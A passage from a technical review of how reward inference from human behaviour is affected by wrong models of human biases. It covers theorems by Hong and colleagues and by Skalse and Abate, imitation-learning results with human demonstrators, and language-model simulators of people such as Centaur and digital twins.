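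In the other test, the observer assumed the wrong form of myopia. Some demonstrators stopped counting rewards after a fixed number of steps, while the observer assumed that they counted all rewards but discounted them too steeply. Other demonstrators discounted too steeply, while the observer assumed a fixed horizon. The observer did better than the Boltzmann observer in both cases.

The fork shows how an observer that assumes one form of myopia can still draw sound inferences about a demonstrator with another. Suppose the demonstrator has a three-step horizon, but the observer assumes full foresight with a discount factor of 0.5. Under that assumption, a reward of 4 that is five steps away is worth only 0.125. The observer assigns the near choice a probability of 98.8% if R is 4 and 99.2% if R is 1, so seeing that choice rightly has almost no effect on its estimate of R. If the fork is only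 three steps from the far reward and the demonstrator walks on, the observer had given that choice a low probability, but it still infers a probability of 0.86 that R = 4.

An observer that assumes the right type of bias but gets its strength slightly wrong can do worse than this. Suppose the demonstrator sees two steps ahead, the observer assumes three, and the far reward is three steps away. The demonstrator takes the near reward because it can't see the far one, but the observer assumes it could. If R is 4, the observer's log loss is 9.4, the same as if it had assumed unlimited foresight, so at this fork a one-step mistake removes the whole benefit of modeling the bias.

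The Boltzmann observer again had a fixed β of 10, which favours the bias models. Chan and colleagues also kept the errors within a family of biases they had chosen. They did not report what happens when, for example, an observer assumes optimism but the demonstrator is short-sighted. They add that an approximate model of the bias may be enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann noise, but that an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one.

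### Mistakes about what people can do, know and plan

A designer who codes the right bias can still be wrong about the person's situation. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans discuss mistakes about which actions a person can take, what information they have, and how far ahead they plan.

Someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink. An observer that assumes the person knew about the closure may infer that they like walking. An observer that wrongly believes an action was available may conclude that the person didn't take it because they strongly dislike it. It can also be hard to decide what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal little about the pilot's values, but a program that classifies it as an ordinary action will treat it as evidence of those values.

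Steinhardt and Evans also work through a case of procrastination, in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. If Alice were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or never, but she waits until the last possible day.

One observer assumes that Alice is rational apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown strength. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean the task is not worth doing. When she finishes the task on the ninth day, it attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. A second observer allows for either noise alone or hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about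 the task.

The second observer is safer because it does not commit to a bias in advance. But the example cannot show which estimate is more accurate, because the essay specifies only Alice's behaviour and not her true R. The second observer's wider model also would not help if Alice had been waiting for a colleague to send her some data, because neither observer's model includes that explanation.

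Another of their examples concerns choosing between models. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal might wrongly predict two days off and score 98%. A researcher who selected the better predictor would choose the wrong reward. The mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model predicts that the person would ignore it.

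Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that a model with the right goal will also predict the details of the work better, but they warn that this expectation has failed before. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence. This is only an analogy, but it gives some reason to expect that a more realistic bias model could predict less accurately than a cruder one.

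### When a small error in the model stays small

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

In their setting, a parameter θ describes the reward. The person follows a policy π*, and the observer assumes a policy π̃. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under π̃. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

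D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a | s) · log [π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)]

This divergence is the extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the observer's model instead of a perfect one. If the person chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the model assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04.

The discouraging result, Theorem 2, applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues can construct a person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error between that person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half of the largest possible value.

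In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ), so a high θ favours high numbers. Suppose the only recorded choice is close to 1. A Boltzmann observer infers that θ is close to 1. In fact, the person's θ is close to 0, but the person is also attracted to a tiny interval around the recorded number, which makes numbers there a billion times more probable than the Boltzmann model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number from it only about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is about 0.012.

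The theorem requires that each recorded action be the person's most likely one, but this does not rule out unusual data. With continuous actions, "most likely" refers to the probability density at a single point, and the person in the example almost never chooses a number from the interval where the density is highest. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely to occur in practice. That seems right, since the person's bias has to match the particular actions that were recorded. Still, the theorem shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a good reward.

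### A bound that depends on curvature

The encouraging result, Theorem 3, adds a condition on how the probability of an action changes with θ. The policies must be strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downward everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. The curve can then have at most one peak. Under this condition,

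E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) · E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one. The KL divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits, with the reward set to its true value.

With plenty of data, moving from θ* to θ̃ can improve the observer's predictions by at most D, because no model can predict the person better than the person's own probabilities do. The log probabilities curve at a rate of at least c, so a parameter at distance d from the best-fitting one must predict worse by at least (c/2) · d². Therefore (c/2) · d² can't be larger than D. For example, with c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the inferred parameter is at most 0.2 from the true one.

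The bound covers only the error from using the wrong model. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would find the true parameter exactly from the same data. They set aside the ambiguities described in the first section, such as potential shaping.

Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. In a 3-by-3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the person move up can't tell whether θ is low or high. The likelihood of θ therefore has two peaks, and a small error in the model may be enough to make the wrong peak higher.

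The condition also fails when behaviour doesn't depend on the reward. At the fork, the observer that assumes a three-step horizon gives the near choice the same probability for every R. Its curve is flat, so no positive c exists and the theorem doesn't apply. In Chan and colleagues' simulated motorway merge, the driver with a horizon of 7 behaved much the same under all four rewards, which is nearly as bad. As stated, the condition must hold for every action in every state, so a single state where the reward makes no difference violates it. Hong and colleagues expect a weaker condition would be enough.

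Theorem 3 is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that the best predictor of behaviour recovered almost none of the reward. They measured how well the planner predicted behaviour when combined with the reward it had inferred, while the theorem's bound uses predictions made with the true reward. Researchers can calculate the accuracy of those predictions only when they know the person's goal. They could therefore use the theorem to check a bias model in an experiment that assigns people a goal, before applying the model to unknown goals, but they could not do this check with only recorded traffic.

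Hong and colleagues also calculate how large the model error can be for particular biases. If the observer assumes a discount factor of γ̃ and the person's is γ*, then

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. This guarantees that the model error shrinks to zero as the mistake does, but the limit is very loose. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a mistake of 0.01 allows a divergence of 500. The candidate values of θ run from 1 to 4, so the squared error can never be more than 9 anyway. The theorem would rule out nothing here unless c were above about 110.

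The errors in simulation were much milder. The gridworlds contained a distant goal, a closer waypoint worth 1, and lava. A move went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The demonstrators underestimated this risk or discounted future rewards too steeply, and the observer assumed neither bias. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the observer's model of the demonstrator. A continuous version of Lunar Lander gave a similar result for demonstrators who misjudged the power of their engines.

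Hong and colleagues' result looks more favourable to noise models than Chan and colleagues' finding that the Boltzmann assumption did great harm. The difference is partly due to scoring, since Hong and colleagues used a single best estimate from a limited range instead of log loss. They also varied each bias from zero upwards, so many of their demonstrators were nearly rational.

### Ten people in Lunar Lander

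Hong and colleagues then repeated the test with human data, using Lunar Lander with a simplified set of actions. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad, on a scale from 0 to 1. They recorded ten people playing, pooled the recordings and trained a network to imitate them. The network tended to crash the lander before moving it far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. The researchers attribute this to people's difficulty accounting for gravity.

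They treated the imitation as the true human policy and gradually improved the observer's model. The model acted like the imitation with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α increased, the model error and the error in the inferred pad position both fell. In the reverse test, the observer always assumed a near-optimal pilot while the demonstrator moved from near-optimal towards the imitation, and the reward error again followed the model error.

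Much of this result was certain in advance. If a model contains a share α of the true policy, its KL divergence falls by at least the same share, whatever the policy is. When α reaches 1, the observer's model is identical to the demonstrator, which makes the test an inverse crime. The experiment does show what happens at intermediate values of α, where the reward error could have stayed high or fluctuated. The error fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

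A designer can't improve a bias model by mixing in the true policy, because that requires already having the true policy. The designer might instead add a correction for gravity, which would remove one error and leave others. The resulting model could match people better in some situations and worse in others. The study didn't test any coded bias of this kind, not even the model of mistaken physics that Reddy and colleagues had already fitted to people playing the same game.

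To infer where the pad is, an observer must know how people would fly towards every position it might have, but the paper also does not explain how the imitation depends on the pad's position. The appendix says only that the near-optimal policies receive that position as an input. The study describes only three positions. If people flew to only those three, the "true" human policy for the rest would be partly the network's extrapolation.

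Another reason for caution is that the demonstrators included members of the researchers' own laboratory, according to the acknowledgements. They may play differently from other people, and averaging across the ten pilots may describe how none of them actually plays. A single number between 0 and 1 is also far simpler than the trade-offs a driver makes between speed, comfort and safety. The result is encouraging for inferring one unknown target in a task the observer otherwise understands.

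### Why two sets of theorems disagree

Skalse and Abate studied the same problem in 2024 and concluded that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification. Unlike Hong and colleagues, they asked which demonstrators an observer can misjudge and still be guaranteed to infer a reward close to the true one.

A Boltzmann observer is safe if and only if the demonstrator behaves exactly like a Boltzmann agent with a slightly different reward. At the fork, the short-sighted demonstrator with R = 4 behaves like a far-sighted Boltzmann agent with R = 0. This difference in reward is large, so it is not safe to ignore the bias.

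Skalse and Abate then prove that even a tiny change in behaviour can lead to the wrong inferred reward. If a person's reward is close to zero everywhere, the Boltzmann model predicts almost random choices, and it predicts almost the same choices for the opposite reward. A small change in behaviour can therefore reverse the conclusion. Excluding rewards that are close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large amount of potential shaping makes a reward numerically large without changing behaviour. The part of the reward that does affect behaviour can still be close to zero.

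A small mistake about a person's discount factor can also lead to a large mistake about their reward. For example, suppose a person can go from A to C directly or through B. If we take any reward function, add 900 to the reward for the step from A to B, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the step from B to C, the two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. An observer who assumes 0.9 can't distinguish the old reward from the new one and may infer either. But if the person's discount factor is 0.89, the detour is worth 10 more under the new reward than under the old one. With larger changes to the reward, this difference can be as large as one likes, however small the mistake in the discount factor.

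Mistaken beliefs about transitions have a similar effect. Suppose a demonstrator thinks the ground is slippery, so that an attempt to move right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for all three outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so the demonstrator behaves the same under either. If the ground is actually firm, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

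These results apply to bias models as well as ordinary ones. A myopia model that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 is not guaranteed to infer a good reward if the person's discount factor is 0.51. On this analysis, improving the model does not guarantee a good reward unless the model becomes perfect. Hong and colleagues conclude instead that better models should steadily give better inferred rewards.

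The two groups disagree partly because they allow different rewards. The discount-factor example depends on rewards of 900 and −1,000 that nearly cancel. If the observer knew that no such pair was possible and that the changes were at most 1, the same mistake would shift the value of the detour by only 0.01. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer knew the whole reward function except for one number. Skalse and Abate point out that such a restriction must not exclude the true reward.

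They also object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because a small reward and its opposite are very close by that measure. This matters less in the gridworlds and Lunar Lander, where the other rewards are fixed and known. If a known goal is worth 3, for example, it hardly matters whether turning left is worth 0.01 or -0.01 to the person. For a reward learned from scratch, the squared distance could be badly misleading.

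The two groups also define failure differently. Skalse and Abate consider a model not robust if it fails for a single pair of rewards, even if it works for most others. They suggest a version that measures how often large errors occur when the true reward comes from a known distribution. Hong and colleagues instead bound an average error, but only under a condition that they did not show to be typical and that Skalse and Abate call opaque.

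A designer who wants to find one unknown target in a familiar task has good reason to follow the more hopeful analysis, but one who wants to learn an unrestricted reward function and use it under new conditions has more reason to take the worst case seriously. The earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes an exception for narrow domains, where it says a fully accurate model of behaviour may be possible.

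For some biases, even a perfect model would not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of an agent that discounts hyperbolically generally does not contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for it. This holds even when the observer models the discounting correctly.

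### Several biases at once

People probably have several biases at once, as Chan and colleagues note, and some may be unknown. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator with two biases, but their exact model included both. They did not test a model that included only one.

Modelling one bias can be worse than modelling none if a person has two biases that partly cancel. Suppose the far reward at the fork appears only half the time. A rational person with a discount factor of 0.9 would walk to it if R were above 3.4. A myopic person with a discount factor of 0.8, who is also optimistic enough to think the reward is certain, would walk to it if R were above 3.1. An observer with no bias model would infer from this person's walk that R is above 3.4, which is nearly right. An observer who corrects only for the myopia would infer that R is above 6.1 and greatly overestimate the reward.

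An observer can reduce this risk by considering several planners at once, as Steinhardt and Evans's second observer does. At the original fork, suppose the observer assigns equal probability to a far-sighted demonstrator and one with a three-step horizon, with β = 5 in both cases. After one near choice, it gives R = 4 a probability of 0.35. If R is 4 and the demonstrator has the three-step horizon, the log loss is 1.06. This is worse than the 0.69 of the observer who knows the horizon, but much better than the 6.7 of the Boltzmann observer.

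More choices by the same person improve the estimate. After ten near choices, the log loss falls to 0.84, because a far-sighted person would probably have taken the far road at least once, even with R = 1. The observer gradually learns that this person is short-sighted and stops treating the near choices as evidence about R.

This depends on knowing that one person made all ten choices. Suppose the choices came from ten unidentified people who all valued the far reward at 4 and happened to be short-sighted. If the observer still assumed that each new person had an even chance of being far-sighted, every near choice would count against R = 4, and the log loss would rise to 6.4. Steinhardt and Evans warn that internet services often have short records of many people, while reward inference would benefit from long records of individuals. They compare such short records to an election poll in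 which a candidate gains two points. Two per cent of voters could have switched to her, or six per cent could have done so while four per cent left.

Hedging across several planners works only if at least one of them is roughly right. Adding more planners makes this more likely, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour with different rewards. This ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann described, limits how much adding planners can help.

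### Biases that change with the task or with practice

A planner fitted to one task may not suit another. Using their chess model, Jacob and colleagues inferred deeper search in games that gave each player more time, so a planning horizon fitted to fast games would probably be too short for slow ones.

At the fork, one of the two possible errors can be much worse than the other. Suppose a person sees three steps ahead when in a hurry and the whole road otherwise. If the observer fits the horizon to hurried choices and applies it to careful ones, it ignores good evidence and has a log loss of 0.69. If it fits the horizon to careful choices and applies it to hurried ones, its log loss can reach 6.7. An unsure designer might therefore prefer to assume the shorter horizon, at least when the near reward is known. If it is unknown, assuming too short a horizon can cause the confident error described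 at the start of this section.

Practice changes people's mistakes too. Hong and colleagues simulated learners in Lunar Lander by stopping a program's training early, while the observer assumed the pilot was fully trained. Again, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error, so an observer could still locate the pad fairly well from a nearly trained pilot. But each simulated learner's skill stayed the same throughout its recording, while a person improves from one landing to the next.

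A single bias model fitted to a person's whole learning period would average their beginner and experienced play. It would correct too little in the early landings and too much in the later ones, where it could treat deliberate choices as errors. An experimenter could check for this by fitting one model to early attempts at known targets and another to late attempts, then testing which model better infers a hidden target from the person's next few landings.

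## Can better simulated people replace real ones?

A program trained on records of human behaviour might reproduce errors that researchers haven't noticed and so can't write into a bias model. It could also give thousands of demonstrations, more than any human subject would have the patience for. If its errors resembled people's, it would test reward inference better than demonstrators with hand-coded biases do.

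### Human demonstrations can change which method wins

The most direct evidence that the kind of demonstrator matters comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act like a demonstrator. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare versions of one popular method. The method trains a network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's. For each step, the discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the demonstrator. A formula turns D into a reward, which the machine learns to increase by acting more like the demonstrator.

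Eight of the ten tasks used demonstrations from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and two used human ones. Only two environments had both kinds, so the comparison rests on them. In one, a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door, and in the other it hammers a nail. The best formula for the reward depended on who had given the demonstrations:

- ln D − ln(1 − D) worked best with the trained agents' demonstrations.
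- −ln(1 − D) worked best with the human ones.

Orsini and colleagues show this reversal in a bar chart without giving its size as a number. They suspect it arises because a machine cannot copy these people exactly. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, while the machine always had to act for 200 steps. With an ideal discriminator, the first formula penalises the machine without limit for reaching a state that the demonstrator never reached. The second minimises a measure of mismatch that can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so it tolerates some unavoidable differences.

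The effects of other design choices also depended on the demonstrator. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped with most of the trained agents' demonstrations but hurt with the human ones. Human demonstrations worked better with smaller discriminators that learned more slowly.

The scores also differed a lot. The last column shows the final score that the top 5% of settings exceeded, converted from the paper's normalised results back into points.

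| Task | Demonstrator | Demonstrator's points | Learner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Trained agent | 2,882 | about 2,600 |
| Door | Human | 796 | about 650 |
| Hammer | Trained agent | 12,794 | about 16,200 |
| Hammer | Human | 3,071 | about 3,600 |

Machines that learned from trained agents scored at least four times as many points as those that learned from humans. Most of that gap already existed between the demonstrators, since each machine scored fairly close to its own demonstrator or higher. The gap also makes the reversal harder to explain. The human demonstrations scored lower and varied in length, so the second formula may suit any weak or irregular demonstrator, human or not. A comparison with a poorly trained agent that could also stop early would help separate these explanations.

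The points also don't quite measure what the people wanted. A person might stop once the door was nearly open, although opening it fully earned the most points. Orsini and colleagues still consider the points a reasonable measure, but they caution against drawing general conclusions from two environments.

The study tested imitation rather than reward inference. It scored the machines' behaviour but did not check whether the reward computed from D matched the demonstrator's. If a machine imitated its demonstrator perfectly, even an ideal discriminator would output D = 0.5 everywhere. The two formulas would then give constant rewards of 0 and 0.69, which contain no information about what the demonstrator wanted. The result does show that the best-performing method can change when people replace synthetic demonstrators.

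A later paper, *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also uses synthetic data, adding generated demonstrations that resemble an expert's. It reports an average return of 3,441 on a simulated hopping task, 89 more than the previous best method. More data of the same kind can help a learner, but it can't show whether the method would also outperform others with human demonstrators.

### A model that predicts people but doesn't act like them

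A simulator for many tasks has to learn from many experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made about 10.7 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025. Even *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, notes that the model, also called Centaur, predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

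Predicting a person's next choice is easier than acting like that person for a whole session. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, picks the first for 55 turns, notices that it has started to pay out less, and picks the second for the remaining 45. This person repeats the previous choice 98 times out of 99. A model that repeats the last choice with a probability of 0.99 has an average log loss of only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. But the model's choices don't depend on wins and losses, so when it plays by itself, it will switch machines at the right time only by chance.

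Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both on predicting people's choices and on playing by itself. In their slot-machine task, the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the Llama model it came from. But when it played by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines. Llama switched more convincingly.

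The choices in that test came from a simple learning program, so the test does not directly compare Centaur with people. A second task used choices by 31 people, who could pick freely between two machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as a model designed for such tasks, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. Centaur had trained on this task. In a card-sorting task it had not trained on, it predicted choices less well than a specialised model and made many more errors than people do.

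Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur also differs considerably from people in more basic abilities, namely short-term memory and reaction time, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

These criticisms matter for reward inference because a demonstrator has to produce its own behaviour. If Centaur never switches machines, the observer sees an error that nobody deliberately added, but people may not make that error.

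### Helpful assistants are worse models of people

Most researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people choose the assistant versions because these are the easiest to prompt. An assistant starts as a base model, which only learns to predict the next word in text, and is then post-trained to follow instructions or reason correctly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a new collection of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people, with about 3.5 times as much data as Psych-101.

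Base models gave the human responses a higher probability than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations from post-training for instruction following, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for image processing. These effects are small by psychology's usual standards, but they grew in newer models. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models were improving.

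The post-trained models' most likely answer matched people's less often than the base models' did, so overconfidence in one answer can't alone explain their poorer fit. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, the more convenient post-trained models lack the errors that a test of bias models needs.

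Further training can also help when it targets human behaviour. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted behaviour better than the model it was trained from, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). But this study measured prediction, so it doesn't address Namazova and colleagues' objection about how Centaur behaves by itself.

The study also tested whether a model predicts people better when each transcript begins with facts about the person, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. The effect was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. This undercuts a proposal in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) to simulate particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. Reward inference usually concerns one person's wants and errors, so an average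 person is a poor substitute.

### Digital twins of 1,784 people

A few facts may not be enough to capture an individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and known biases. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and asked each person's "digital twin" the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from views on hiring by algorithm to willingness to share a news article.

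To score accuracy, they divided the average gap between people's answers and their twins' answers by the range of possible answers, then subtracted the result from 1. For each outcome, they also calculated how strongly the twins' answers correlated with the people's.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
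| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. The correlation is more informative about individuals, and at 0.197 it accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The best alternative set-up reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, though Peng and colleagues point out that Centaur's older base model or their prompt format may be the cause.

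They describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model that knew only the demographic facts.
- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
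- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew too much and made too few mistakes.

The last distortion is the most serious for a test of bias models. Twins did not show the compromise effect, for example, in which people favour a middle option because it lies between two extremes. They also showed no default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a newly designed experiment, but they showed a strong one in a classic published experiment. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model having read about the classic experiment.

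A simulator with this flaw would mostly reproduce biases that researchers have already named, in the settings where they found them. Hand-coded demonstrators have the same limitation, but it is harder to see in a simulator.

Richer information may reduce some of these problems. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), since revised to apply Peng and colleagues' benchmarks, reports that its simulations agreed more with the participants than with the base model, whereas the twins agreed more with the base model. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) lists the loss of individual differences among the known faults of simulated people, and addresses it directly by training a model on both individual answers and the average and spread of answers in groups. Matching a group's spread would make a set of simulated people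 more realistic, but it would not ensure that any one of them makes the same errors as a particular person.

### How accurate a simulator needs to be

A simulator can be wrong about how often people make an error and still lead to the right choice of method. At the fork from the first section, the Boltzmann observer with β = 5 has an average log loss of about 3.3 with short-sighted demonstrators and 0.19 with far-sighted ones. The short-horizon observer has a loss of 0.69 with both, so the Boltzmann observer does better overall only if fewer than about 16% of demonstrators are short-sighted.

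Suppose half of real people are short-sighted at this fork. A simulator in which only a quarter are short-sighted would be badly wrong about people but would still favour the short-horizon observer. A hyper-rational simulator in which 10% are short-sighted would favour the Boltzmann observer, which is the wrong choice for the real people.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, make a general version of this argument and give some evidence for it. They had language-model agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and revise the losing theory. Centaur stood in for the human subjects throughout. After 25 rounds, they tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The mean squared errors in the predicted share of choices were 0.021 and 0.034, compared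 with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories that started the process. Theories that the same process had developed with people reached 0.018, but they had an advantage because they were developed on those same ten experiments.

This is the best evidence so far that work on simulated people can carry over to real ones, but the conditions were favourable. The task closely resembled some of Centaur's training data, every choice was independent of the last, and nobody received feedback. Jagadish and colleagues list these as likely reasons for the success, and expect a simulator to be less reliable further from its training data. Most reward inference concerns sequences of actions, in which each action determines the next situation, and Centaur's own play went wrong on tasks with sequences and feedback.

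### Giving a simulated person something to want

A reliable simulator's errors would not come from the observer's own equations, so using it to test reward inference would avoid the inverse crime. An experimenter could also give the same simulated person a hundred different goals, or replay one decision with a single detail changed. This is harder with real people because fatigue and practice change how they behave.

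But the simulator would have no true reward to recover. Centaur turns a transcript into probabilities for the next response, and nothing inside it is labelled as what the simulated person wants. Unlike the demonstrators Chan and colleagues built, it was not made from a reward function and a planner. We can't infer a reward from its behaviour alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

The experimenter can assign a reward in the prompt, for example by stating that each win is worth a point. In the slot-machine task, a run that stays with the first machine for all 100 turns averages 50 points, no better than choosing at random, while a player who always knew the better machine would average 80. This run is a serious mistake if points are the true reward. But if the prompt had little influence and the model was just repeating itself, scoring an observer against the points would be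 meaningless.

One check would be to change the assigned reward and see whether the behaviour changes too. If wins on the second machine become worth ten points and the simulator still never chooses that machine, the points are not guiding its choices. Passing this check would be necessary but not sufficient, because Centaur learned from people who may also have wanted to finish quickly or avoid boredom. Its choices could reflect those wishes as well as people's mistakes, and the instructed goal would then be incomplete, just as it is for human subjects.

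A limited search found no studies that use a general simulator, such as Centaur or a digital twin, as the demonstrator for reward inference. Hong and colleagues' imitation of ten Lunar Lander players comes close, but it covers only one game. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant works with a simulated human whose goal the researchers draw at random from about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, so a true reward exists, but the aim is to train a useful assistant, not to compare bias models. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model as the observer that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, not as the demonstrator.

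Anyone running the missing study would first have to show that the simulator makes the same kinds of errors as people on the chosen task. That requires records of people pursuing known goals on the same task, and the experimenter could use those records to test the observers on people directly. A simulator would still be useful for trying many versions of the task to find those where a bias model and fitted Boltzmann noise give different reward estimates. Jagadish and colleagues similarly recommend using simulated subjects in the early rounds and people once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the simulator's training data.
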